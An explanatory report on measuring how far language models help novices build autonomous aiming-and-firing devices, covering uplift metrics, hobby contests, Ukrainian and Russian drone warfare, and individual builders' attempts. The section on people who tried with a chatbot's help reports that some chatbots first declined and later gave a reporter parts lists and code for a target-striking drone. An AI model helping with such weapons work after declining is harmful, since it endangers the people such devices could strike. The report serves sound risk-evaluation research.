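# Measuring how much language models help novices build automated aiming and firing hardware

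## What is being measured and why it is hard

Automated kinetic targeting hardware is any physical device that senses a target, aims at it and fires or strikes with little or no human control. The term covers both a military drone that steers itself into a vehicle and a toy turret that shoots foam darts at whoever walks past. Whoever builds such a device has to make these functions work together. The know-how is dual use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses.

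Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer technical questions and write software. As coding agents, they also run that software and correct it over many steps. They may let people without engineering training build automated aiming and firing hardware. AI companies and governments want to know how far this is true because the answer affects what models should decline to help with. The evidence so far is indirect, and interpreting it requires being clear about what is being measured.

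### Three separate questions

Discussion of the risk tends to run together three questions:

1. Can a model write the software for such a device on its own?
2. Does a model help a novice finish a device that works?
3. Do models raise the number of people whom such devices harm?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The tests in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) bear on the software question. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had models write flight software for simulated drones, with no novice involved and no physical drone. It calls the restriction to simulation "a clear limitation" and expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. A model's score when working alone sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much it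 helps a novice. A model could do very well on such a test and still leave a novice with a machine that does not move, because the novice cannot describe what is wrong with it. A model too weak to write the whole program may still help a novice complete the single step at which he would have given up.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers measure people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same tasks. The AI-alone condition shows how much of a good joint result is model output that the person merely relayed.

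A working device causes harm only if its owner uses it on a person. Even then, the attacker might otherwise have used a gun or a car, so estimating the harm that models cause requires subtracting the attacks that would have happened anyway by other means.

### Uplift in points and as a ratio

The question about novices is the one that an experiment can answer most directly, and the quantity at stake is called uplift: the difference a model makes to a person's chance of success, compared with the same person having only the internet and other ordinary resources. As a formula:

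Uplift = P(success with model and internet) − P(success with internet alone)

P stands for probability, and "success" is an outcome the researchers define in advance, such as a device that passes a set test within six weeks. Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the model, because people learn from their first attempt at the task, so they compare groups instead. In a randomized controlled trial, they randomly assign people to have the model or not. The groups then differ on average only in access to the model, and the difference between their success rates estimates the average uplift.

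Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide:

Relative uplift = P(success with model and internet) ÷ P(success with internet alone)

Here 1 means that the model makes no difference and 3 means that it triples the chance of success. The two forms can give very different impressions of the same result. In an invented example, 2% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 6% succeed when they also have a model. The success rate triples, which is a rise of four percentage points, or 40 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. The table shows this example with two other invented cases.

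| Internet alone | With model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 points | 2 |
| 2% | 6% | 3 | 4 points | 40 |
| 40% | 44% | 1.1 | 4 points | 40 |

The top two rows could both be reported as a threefold rise, although one adds twenty times as many devices as the other. The bottom row shows a relative rise too small to make a headline, but it adds as many devices as the middle row.

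The ratio has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks that are scored in different ways. But it works poorly when the unaided success rate is low or high. If 40% of people succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold rise as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. A fivefold rise is impossible once more than a fifth of people succeed unaided, and the invented rise from 2% to 6% would also fall short because it is only threefold.

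If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues read this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have at all. That is correct if the true success rate without the model is zero, but a trial gives only an observed rate, and no successes among 50 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. An infinite ratio from a small control group may therefore mean very little. For devices that can kill, the difference in percentage points is the safer number to report first, provided that the two underlying rates are reported beside it.

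Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI institute uses it for help to bad actors in particular. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means changes between versions of a model. The word also implies an improvement, but by the formula above, uplift can be zero or negative, as when a novice spends a week following a model's confident but wrong advice. The same guidelines offer a template for stating a result that includes the population, the kind of access, the size of the change with its margin of error, the comparison group and the period, nearly all of which are missing from a claim like "The model tripled success".

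### How many people try

The number of working devices in the world equals the number of people who try to build one multiplied by their chance of success, so even a perfect estimate of uplift would not be enough to calculate it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people a year attempt such a device using the internet alone and 2% succeed, producing two devices. A model could bring the total to six either by raising the success rate to 6% or by making the project look easy enough that 300 people try, with the rate still at 2%. A trial would detect the higher success rate but not the additional attempts, because the experimenter decides how many people take part.

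When both things happen, 300 people succeed at a rate of 6% and the total is 18 devices, 16 more than before. With N for the number of people who try, p for their chance of success, and 0 and 1 for the situation without and with the model, the increase splits into two parts:

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁

The term N₀(p₁ − p₀) is the uplift among the 100 people who would have tried anyway, which is four devices. The other twelve come from the 200 newcomers. The newcomers may well be less persistent than the original hundred, in which case fewer than 6% of them would succeed. The number who try can also fall if people expect a company to notice what they ask its model.

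Hardly anyone estimates how many people try. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. For biological and chemical weapons, it lists the ability (meaningful help to novices) separately from the risk (a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks) and gives no figure connecting the two. The omission is understandable, since people who plan attacks do not answer surveys, but it means that estimating harm from uplift requires judgement.

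### A baseline that moves

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it, so it is only as meaningful as the no-model baseline. For hardware, that baseline keeps changing. Hobbyists post better tutorials, programmers release software that builders once had to write themselves, and parts get cheaper. Each of these raises the success rate of people working without a model.

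OpenAI deals with this by measuring what a model adds relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. (Its definitions may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.) Vaccaro and colleagues compare with whatever conventional tools exist at the time of the study. The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Suppose unaided novices succeeded 1% of the time in 2021 and succeed 2% of the time now, against 6% with a model. Measured from 2021, the uplift is five points, one of which the model did not cause. Measured from today, it is four. If better tutorials later raise the unaided rate to 5% while the rate with a model stays at 6%, comparing with current tools would give an uplift of one point, although novices with a model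 would succeed as often as before. A company that wants to know what its own product adds should look at the uplift, while a police force should probably look at the success rate with a model.

Measured uplift also depends on whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, count as part of the ordinary internet. If they do, the uplift from a new commercial model shrinks to its lead over the free ones. Every company could then truthfully report a small uplift for each release even if the releases together had a large effect. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience running uplift studies, one of whom called this a "boiling frog" problem. The paper distinguishes the baseline, a reference point for comparing results across studies or years, from the control group,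 the participants in a particular trial who do without the model. It is also hard to stop the control group from using a chatbot, which they can easily open in a browser. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where participants who do not get the drug can rarely obtain it elsewhere.

A researcher who helped run a biology trial with 153 novices wrote for the evaluation group METR (2026) that, before the trial measured it, the novices' unaided ability had been a major point of disagreement. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so what novices could do with a model's help was changing too.

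### Who counts as a novice

A novice is a person without training in the engineering skills that the task needs. Studies define the term differently, and the definition affects the result. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which would exclude many people who are novices in the everyday sense. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning, set both a minimum and a maximum level of training. Participants in the chemical part needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a small study, recruited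 people who had never done such laboratory work, but all of them were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is not a typical workplace.

"Novice" is harder to define for hardware, because the task needs several skills that few people have together. A car mechanic who cannot program and a web developer who has never held a drill are both novices at some part of the job, but a model that writes good software would help the mechanic much more. An average over a mixed group of recruits would hide this difference. The average is also not quite what matters for safety because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, the concern is what a determined bad actor gains, rather than what a typical user gains.

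How much a model helps also depends on the user's skill with it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning how. METR's author similarly notes that a trial measures the model and its user together, so a weak result may mean a weak model or people who had not yet learned to use a strong one. The people of most concern also do not volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit students or professionals instead. Their motives and patience differ from an attacker's in ways that nobody has measured.

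### Skill that resists writing down

The remaining difficulty is working out what a model could pass on to a novice at all. A Physics Today article on how states learn to build nuclear weapons quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) similarly distinguished terrorists' abstract technical knowledge from the practical knowledge that comes from experience, and used this distinction to dispute the common view that the internet could replace training camps.

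Hands-on skill is the ability to carry out physical work and to notice and fix what goes wrong in it. Software is explicit almost by definition, and a finished program is easy to copy, but the skill of assembling a machine and diagnosing its faults is harder to pass on. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore reserve the term "real uplift" for a gain in what an unskilled person can do with actual equipment, as distinct from a gain in knowledge. A study in which experts grade participants' written plans tests knowledge, so it can find a large effect where a study that required a working object would find none.

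The word "perhaps" in Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition is important here, since some practical knowledge is tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down. A model that answers follow-up questions about a fault in one person's build might supply some of this knowledge where tutorials do not. Other practical knowledge may come only with repetition. How much of the skill in building hardware is of each kind is an empirical question, and the answer probably determines how much a chatbot can help.

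### The evidence there is

No published trial has randomly assigned novices to build automated kinetic targeting hardware with or without a model. The ethical objection is that a successful trial would produce weapons and people newly able to make more. Researchers can instead run trials on harmless proxy tasks that use some of the same skills. Project Fetch, in which Anthropic had teams program a robot dog with or without Claude, is the closest in subject, and the biology trials test hands-on work most carefully. These trials can show a model's causal effect, but only on the proxy task.

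The other evidence lacks a comparison group, the right participants, or both. Records of what hobbyists and wartime workshops built without chatbots provide some evidence about the baseline, but they mostly cover people who succeeded, since failed projects leave few traces. Published accounts by individuals who tried with a chatbot's help can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Solo tests provide evidence about the software. Reports of misuse on live AI services come closest to covering the people of concern, but a company can only report the users it catches, and it cannot know what they would have managed without its model.

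## What hobbyists and wartime workshops built without chatbots

People were building machines that aim and fire by themselves long before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In 2006, a robot contest at DEF CON, an annual computer-security conference in Las Vegas, required teams to build a machine that could shoot down white targets one to three inches across from ten feet away, with no human control. Six teams entered, and all six hit many targets. The winners, four computer science and computer engineering students from the University of Utah, shot down 28 in 37 seconds.

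### Who the hobbyists were

Three undergraduates in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois started building a machine for the 2008 contest in autumn 2007, according to their department's account (Eichmann, 2008). They had years of engineering training and jobs waiting at technology companies, and they worked in a university project laboratory with help from the department's machine shop. By the following April, after about two terms, their $400 machine could fire plastic pellets at cardboard targets ten feet away and hit about 12 of them in two to three minutes with 75% accuracy. They still wanted better software, and the machine shop was still making a part for them.

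By July 2012 the hobby was familiar enough to joke about. The Rumpus' *The DIY Sentry Gun Scene* (2012) describes an open-source turret for paintball or airsoft guns that watched for movement and fired at it. Its makers put the price at $110 and "all your free time", the closest they came to a labour estimate. For the baseline, the open release matters more than the price, because people who wanted a toy turret no longer had to write tracking software from scratch.

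Schools and universities were teaching similar skills on a much larger scale. In 2006, 1,133 teams of secondary-school students entered a competition in which robots threw balls into goals, including during a ten-second period with no driver. The goals were in fixed positions, so a robot could score without having to locate them. Since 2015, Chinese university students have competed every year in a robotics contest modelled on shooting sports. These students have mentors, budgets and teammates, and they spend months on a machine. By 2016, drones that follow a person were an ordinary consumer product, sold to people who wanted to film themselves skiing or cycling.

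Nearly everyone in this record whose background is known was an engineer or was training to be one. They were also building toys, and hitting a cardboard disc indoors is a far easier test than a weapon would have to pass.

### The drone that chased people

The best-known demonstration is a video that Luis Wenus, an entrepreneur and engineer, posted on 2 March 2024. It shows a small, unarmed commercial drone finding people and flying at them at full speed. Wenus built the system with another engineer, Robert Lukoszko. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* (2024) reports that the drone could also recognise faces at short range, so an armed version could have pursued a particular person. Wenus described the project as a game that had frightened him, said that it "literally took just a few hours to build", and called for defences against drones at public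 events. He declined to publish the code, although he describes himself as an "open source absolutist".

The few hours cover only the last stage of the work. A manufacturer had already built a drone that flies steadily, other programmers had developed ways to detect people in images, and both men had spent years becoming engineers. The time is also Wenus's own estimate, from a post meant to alarm people. No outsider timed the work or tested how often the drone reached its target.

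The two men may also have used a chatbot. ChatGPT had been public for more than a year by March 2024, and Live Science does not mention whether they used a coding assistant. Wenus expected such assistants to make the software increasingly easy to write, but noted that building a system like his still took technical knowledge. His drone is therefore weak evidence about what novices can do, with or without a chatbot. It is fairly good evidence that by early 2024 two capable engineers needed very little time, so a model could save them little.

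### Failures that nobody posts

The larger weakness of the hobby record is survivorship bias. People publish the projects that worked and usually don't report the ones that failed, so the published projects give almost no information about the success rate.

The table shows two invented populations of hobbyists. In one the task is hard, and in the other it is fairly easy.

| | Hard task | Easy task |
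|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who succeed | 20 (2%) | 20 (40%) |
| Successes posted online | 10 | 10 |
| People who fail | 980 | 30 |
| Failures posted online | 10 (about 1% of failures) | 10 (a third of failures) |
| Share of posted projects that work | 50% | 50% |

A web search would find the same twenty projects in both cases, half of them working, even though the true success rates differ by a factor of twenty. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to know how many people tried, or how often people who fail report it, and nobody has collected either number. Reported build times are biased in the same way, because only people who finished can report one.

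Contests are more informative because the organisers record scores of zero. DefconBots, the later form of the DEF CON contest, published every team's scores for 2014, when robots had to hit moving targets with lasers. Of the seven teams, two never hit anything in qualifying, and a third hit once in three runs. Of the 30 qualifying runs, 11 scored nothing. The four finalists scored 13, 12, 4 and 2.

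Even among the seven teams keen enough to bring a robot to Las Vegas, two failed completely in qualifying. With so few teams, the failure rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71%. It also leaves out everyone who gave up at home. In a light-hearted list of memorable moments, the organiser mentions two to three thousand people who asked about the competition, so it seems that far more people were interested than entered.

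The same list gives some hints about what goes wrong. One competitor held his robot together with his hands during qualifying. Another team compiled its code for the first time on arrival and hit three targets. The winning robot shot the organiser in the face with its laser. These anecdotes make it hard to believe that software was the only problem, though the results do not record why the two teams scored nothing.

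### How wartime workshops divide the work

The war in Ukraine has produced far more devices than any hobby. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes, according to a September report by Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. United24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* reports that Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022 and now has around 500 manufacturers. Newsweek reported that Russian volunteer groups, as well as the military, were developing AI for drones by 2024. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) recounts that Russia could not at first produce long-range attack drones in large numbers and turned to Iran for technical help. Even with a large arms industry, Russia evidently found it worthwhile to get the know-how from people who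 already had it.

Armed groups elsewhere had started earlier. Islamic State used manually controlled consumer drones to drop small munitions during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and it had workshops and a purchasing network abroad to support them. Resistance groups in Myanmar formed drone units after the 2021 coup. In both places, the builders belonged to organisations that could withstand losing many drones while the builders learned.

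In Ukraine, people with different skills split the work. Pilots fly the drones and usually choose the targets. Builders, who now mostly work in companies, assemble the drones. The programmers who write the software that recognises targets and steers towards them are not beginners. One who goes by "Walrus" is a mathematician and AI instructor who develops drones for the National Guard, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. An analyst told GZERO Media that many Ukrainian engineers did outsourced work for American companies before the war, and that patriotism led a lot of them to join the army. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two of the leading firms making AI drones, was a technology entrepreneur before the invasion, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

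Programmers have made drones easier to fly. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank's study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, finds that a soldier can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and one day. Flying one by hand used to take extensive practice. But these soldiers are using a finished product, while a novice working alone would have to build it.

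The software also needs maintenance. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted that people still had to identify targets for these drones and modify and retrain the models for new surroundings. CSIS finds that recognition models need a steady supply of new battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing how it hides.

The wartime record is a baseline without chatbots only for the first nine months after the full-scale invasion, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Ukrainian and Russian programmers have probably used coding assistants since then, but how much the assistants contributed is unknown.

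### How far the final approach is automated

Most of the automation in use covers the last stretch of the flight. A pilot picks out an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps heading for it after jamming cuts the link. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls this "not exactly a technological revolution" and compares it to the focus tracking in a decent camera.

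Its effect may still be large. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and units now often need one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine. These figures roughly agree, since if each drone succeeds independently with probability p, one hit takes an average of 1 ÷ p drones, which is about eight when p is 12% and 1.3 when p is 75%. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a similar jump, from 20% to 80%.

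None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. Azhnyuk sells the product, and CSIS relied heavily on officials and manufacturers. Units may also use the better drones on different targets or give them to better crews. Those choices probably don't explain all of a gain this large, but its exact size is uncertain.

Adoption has been quick, though accounts differ on when it became widespread. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 with AI features, or about one for every 200 built. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cites the Institute for the Study of War's finding that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale in 2025. The Kyiv Independent, however, calls AI "fairly standard issue" on small attack drones, and the war-reporting site Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones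 and 2026 on mid-range ones. The accounts probably differ partly because they define AI drones differently. Software that keeps tracking a target chosen by a pilot is now common, but drones that choose their own targets are still unusual.

The word "unmanned" causes similar confusion. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. It adds that human operators steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable all-robot attack in December 2024.

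### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated and concluded that an experimental AI system had guided the drone with no human involved in the final decision. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, writes that this could be the first reported case in the war of a completely AI-driven system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

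The fullest open account of the evidence is *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile outlet Meduza. The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could reach them, and they sent out no radio signals. They carried small commercial computers costing a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts who examined the code said it showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe that a person programmed it to fly to the petrol station and that it then picked out the propane tanks on its own.

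The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. They do not show that it selected its target, because a missile flying to preset coordinates has no operator either. The case for target selection depends on the cameras and the code, and the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of the code. Officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. The conclusion that the drone selected its target is plausible, and drones of this design had been found before the attack, but the conclusion comes mainly from Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

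The evidence for an earlier case is even weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim that ten drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 after cutting their own communications. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim and officially fields no such system. According to Fedorov, however, Ukraine has tested drones that select their own targets in Crimea.

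These drones came from a state military and, if Kokhanovskyy is right, a professional developer working with an army. The strikes set a date by which such organisations could probably do this, but they do not provide a success rate for them, let alone for an amateur. Some of the drones over Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate, and nobody outside Russia knows how many earlier versions failed in testing.

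### Why full autonomy is still rare

Most makers of these drones do not describe full autonomy as close, and some do not want it. Andriy Chulyk, who co-founded a company that makes drone guidance systems, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy. He cited Tesla, which has worked on self-driving for ten years with enormous resources and, in his view, still has no product that a person can be sure of. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the same paper that the software can tell a tank from a human but cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She also suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI.

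Euromaidan Press reported in 2025 that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. Much has changed since then, but in September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN still reported, in *Without GPS and Constant Communication*, that the technology could not fully replace the operator. McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist, wrote that month that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had "not yet arrived", though she thought a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

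This is limited reassurance, because an army needs drones that work by the thousand, in bad weather and under jamming, close to its own troops. Azhnyuk said that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations and that mass deployment was the difficult part. A person planning a single attack would need only something like the demonstration, and an attacker who does not care whom he hurts would not need software that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Unreliable machines also kill people. Yildirim reports that the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded before it reached the propane tanks.

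### Vision software is not a chatbot

The programs on guided drones are mostly machine vision, so the drones' success should not be counted as evidence about chatbots, even though news reports call all of this "AI". In CNN's *Ukraine's AI-enabled drones are trying to disrupt Russia's energy industry* (2024), Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, described the software as a model on a chip, trained to identify the terrain and the target. CSIS finds that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small sets of images because they run quickly on cheap hardware. Such a model cannot explain how to build a drone. The Kyiv Independent points out that ChatGPT depends on distant data centres, which a drone cannot reach once it has lost its radio link.

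Vision software runs inside the device during the attack, whereas a language model, if anyone uses one, mostly helps beforehand, when a person is writing code or trying to understand a fault. (The voice-controlled rifle that a hobbyist showed online in 2025 is a partial exception.) The jump in hit rates from 20% to 80% is therefore a kind of uplift, but it measures how much vision software helps a trained unit with a finished drone. It can't be used to estimate how much a chatbot helps a novice who is starting from components.

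### "It was already easy, so models add little"

This argument is somewhat convincing for engineers. If students could build a pellet-firing robot in 2006 and two engineers could make a drone chase people in an afternoon or so, a model cannot raise such people's chance of success by much. If 90% of a group would succeed without a model, using one can raise the group's success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

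The argument fails for novices because the record includes hardly any of them. It shows that trained people could do the work but gives no estimate of how often untrained people could. If novices succeed 2% of the time without a chatbot, their success rate could rise by up to 98 percentage points, and we can't tell from a list of successful engineers' projects how much of that increase a chatbot would produce. Easy access to plans and free software might have raised the novices' rate well above 2%, or it might have led more of them to start projects they never finished.

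### "The remaining obstacle was software, which models now supply"

CSIS reports that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware design in weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer to reproduce. The Illinois students were still working on their targeting programs after two terms, and Wenus expected coding assistants to make that work easier.

But "software" covers several different things here. The Ukrainian companies most closely guard their ability to recognise camouflaged vehicles under battlefield conditions, which comes from combat data that no coding assistant can produce. Detecting a person in an image is much easier, and free software could do it well enough years ago. A working tracking program was available to anyone in 2012. If novices had lacked only software, many of them should have succeeded after that release. There is no sign that they did, although survivorship bias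 makes the evidence hard to interpret. A coding agent could help by adapting existing programs to a particular machine, which may matter a great deal to someone who cannot program at all.

Supplying one skill also affects a lone novice very differently from a workshop. Suppose, for illustration, that a working device takes four skills, including programming, and that each person has a one-in-five chance of having each one, independently of the others. A person working alone needs all four skills, but a group of ten needs only one member with each.

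| | Without a model | With a model that fully supplies the programming |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| Group of ten | (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁴ ≈ 63% | (1 − 0.8¹⁰)³ ≈ 71% |

The model multiplies the lone person's chance by five and still leaves it below 1%. The group's chance rises by only an eighth, but that is about eight percentage points. Real skills are not independent, since people who can program are more likely to know some electronics, and real workshops recruit the people they lack, so these numbers are not estimates of real chances. The pattern depends mainly on whether the other skills stay scarce. If a chatbot could also talk a novice through assembly and fault-finding, the lone person's chance would rise much more steeply, to 20% if only one scarce skill remained. The hobby and wartime records cannot show whether a chatbot can do that, because the people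 in them mostly had those skills already or worked beside someone who did.

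## People who tried with a chatbot's help

Matt Smith, a freelance reporter with thirty years' experience, planned a documentary in which he would build an attack drone by following chatbots' instructions. He wanted to show that anyone who could use a screwdriver, a laptop and WiFi could now make a lethal autonomous weapon. He had no engineering training and calls his computer skills "rudimentary", so he is close to the kind of novice missing from the hobby and wartime records. A few other people have publicly described similar projects, but most of them were engineers or AI specialists.

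### Two novices

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, Smith describes his attempt to build a drone that would find a target by itself and drop chalk on it in place of an explosive. He used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, some of which declined to help at first but later did. They gave him parts lists and instructions for assembly and programming.

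Assembly took months, though Smith gives no exact figure. He spent one month waiting for a kit that never arrived. The chatbots could describe how the machine should go together, but they were bad at guessing that he had put one of a dozen wires in the wrong place, so he consulted drone experts, hired a young man who knew circuitry, and paid freelancers in Africa and South Asia. The South Asian freelancer made some mistakes, and Smith had to hire a local expert to interpret the African freelancer's advice.

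The programming went much faster. Smith said that in one day he had software that could recognise one type of moving target, track it and trigger the release. One chatbot helped him work out what to ask another that specialised in code. Some of the speed probably came from vision software that other people had released years earlier.

Smith ran the drone's main test in late July 2026. In earlier attempts it had tipped over and damaged its propellers, and on one windy day it had rolled away. This time he flew it by remote control and landed it gently, then let it fly itself along a route he had set in advance. It climbed hundreds of feet, followed the route, and crashed a few feet from where it had started. It never selected or struck a target. Because the route was preset, the flight did not test the targeting software, so Smith's claim that the software worked is based only on what he saw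 on the ground.

Joshua Lynch, a US Air Force cadet, began with similar ambitions but worked only on software. His mentor was Laura Niss, an engineer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre that describes him as a complete novice to coding. He wanted an application for his type of tactical team that would recognise targets, manage communications and support autonomous strikes. He worked on it for three months with the paid versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, while taking several courses in AI. He ended up with a prototype that analyses battlefield maps and drafts planning documents.

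Lynch spent most of those three months learning what the chatbots could not do and how to work around it. They often changed parts of the program unrelated to his request. He cut back his plan because of the models' limits and because he was running out of time, and it is impossible to say how much each mattered. It is also unclear how much technical help Niss gave him, since she was both his mentor and an observer studying how his view of AI changed. Even so, she was impressed with the prototype and concluded that such tools could help people without technical training show specialists what they want.

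### Experts with a model

Peter Burke, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of California, Irvine, had models write a drone control station, the program a pilot uses to follow a drone on a map and tell it to take off, land or fly to a chosen point. It does not look for targets. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) reports that no human wrote any of the code, that the job took about two weeks of human time, and that the program controlled a real drone in flight. Three generations of Burke's students had spent years building earlier web-based control stations.

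Burke describes the two-week project with a model as "orders-of-magnitude faster" than the students' work without one, which took several years, but the model does not account for the whole difference. The students were learning as they went, and they had to work out what such a program should do. One version of their work helped set a Guinness record for the longest distance at which anyone had piloted a drone. Burke started the later project with all of that experience behind him, so the comparison is between an expert's latest attempt and students' earlier ones.

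Even Burke had trouble. He abandoned his first attempt after about 16 hours because his conversations with Claude kept reaching their maximum length. He started again in March 2025, when Google released a model that could handle much longer conversations. After roughly 30 more hours, the program still did not fully work, and the model had repeatedly made the same mistake. He finally achieved a successful flight by moving to a better working environment and changing models several times.

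It is harder to tell who did the work in the case that Jared Perlo reported for NBC News. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, a short digest of the story, describes a drone that used facial recognition and AI-written software to follow someone around a house. The digest attributes the finding to "a new evaluation", so researchers probably did the work, rather than Perlo. The best match is *Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. It involved models from the same companies and the same task of finding and following a person indoors, although it describes an office instead of a house.

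If this identification is right, the people involved were far from beginners. Anthropic and Andon Labs call them "AI experts (but not full-time roboticists)". They divided the job into parts and worked with coding agents on the software for each part. The combined software flew an off-the-shelf drone through the whole task. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested working alone, flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The drone that glided through doorways in NBC's story was therefore probably running software that experts and models had produced together. (*Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass Andon Labs' test of this ability.) The headline is right that AI wrote the code, but readers could easily take it to mean that anyone could have got the same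 result by asking.

### The talking rifle

The most famous case is also the least informative about novices. Early in 2025, a video spread online of a man standing beside a motorised rifle and speaking to ChatGPT. He said they were under attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle swung round and fired in both directions, apparently with blanks. Tangermann's *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* describes the builder, who goes by STS 3D, as an engineer. OpenAI cut off his access for breaking its rules against weapons work.

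According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the model interpreted the developer's speech and returned directions that the machine could follow, but Tangermann wrote that it was unclear exactly how he had connected the model to the machine. The developer told the rifle where the attackers were, so the exchange did not show the machine finding a target.

The five cases differ in what the builder already knew and in what the model did. The table calls the model an adviser if it explained things and answered questions, a programmer if it wrote the software, and an interface if it turned a person's words into commands while the device was running. Smith appears twice because he used chatbots for both advice and code.

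| Builder | Model as adviser | Model as programmer | Model as interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Smith | Smith, Lynch | No case |
| Expert | No case | Burke, the team behind NBC's drone | STS 3D |

The rifle has little to do with novices. Without the model, STS 3D would have needed a joystick or a few buttons in place of his voice, and the rifle would still have turned and fired. His chance of building it without ChatGPT's voice service was presumably close to 100%, so there was almost no room for uplift. He may also have used a model to write the control software, though neither report mentions it, but the model would still have been helping an engineer rather than a novice.

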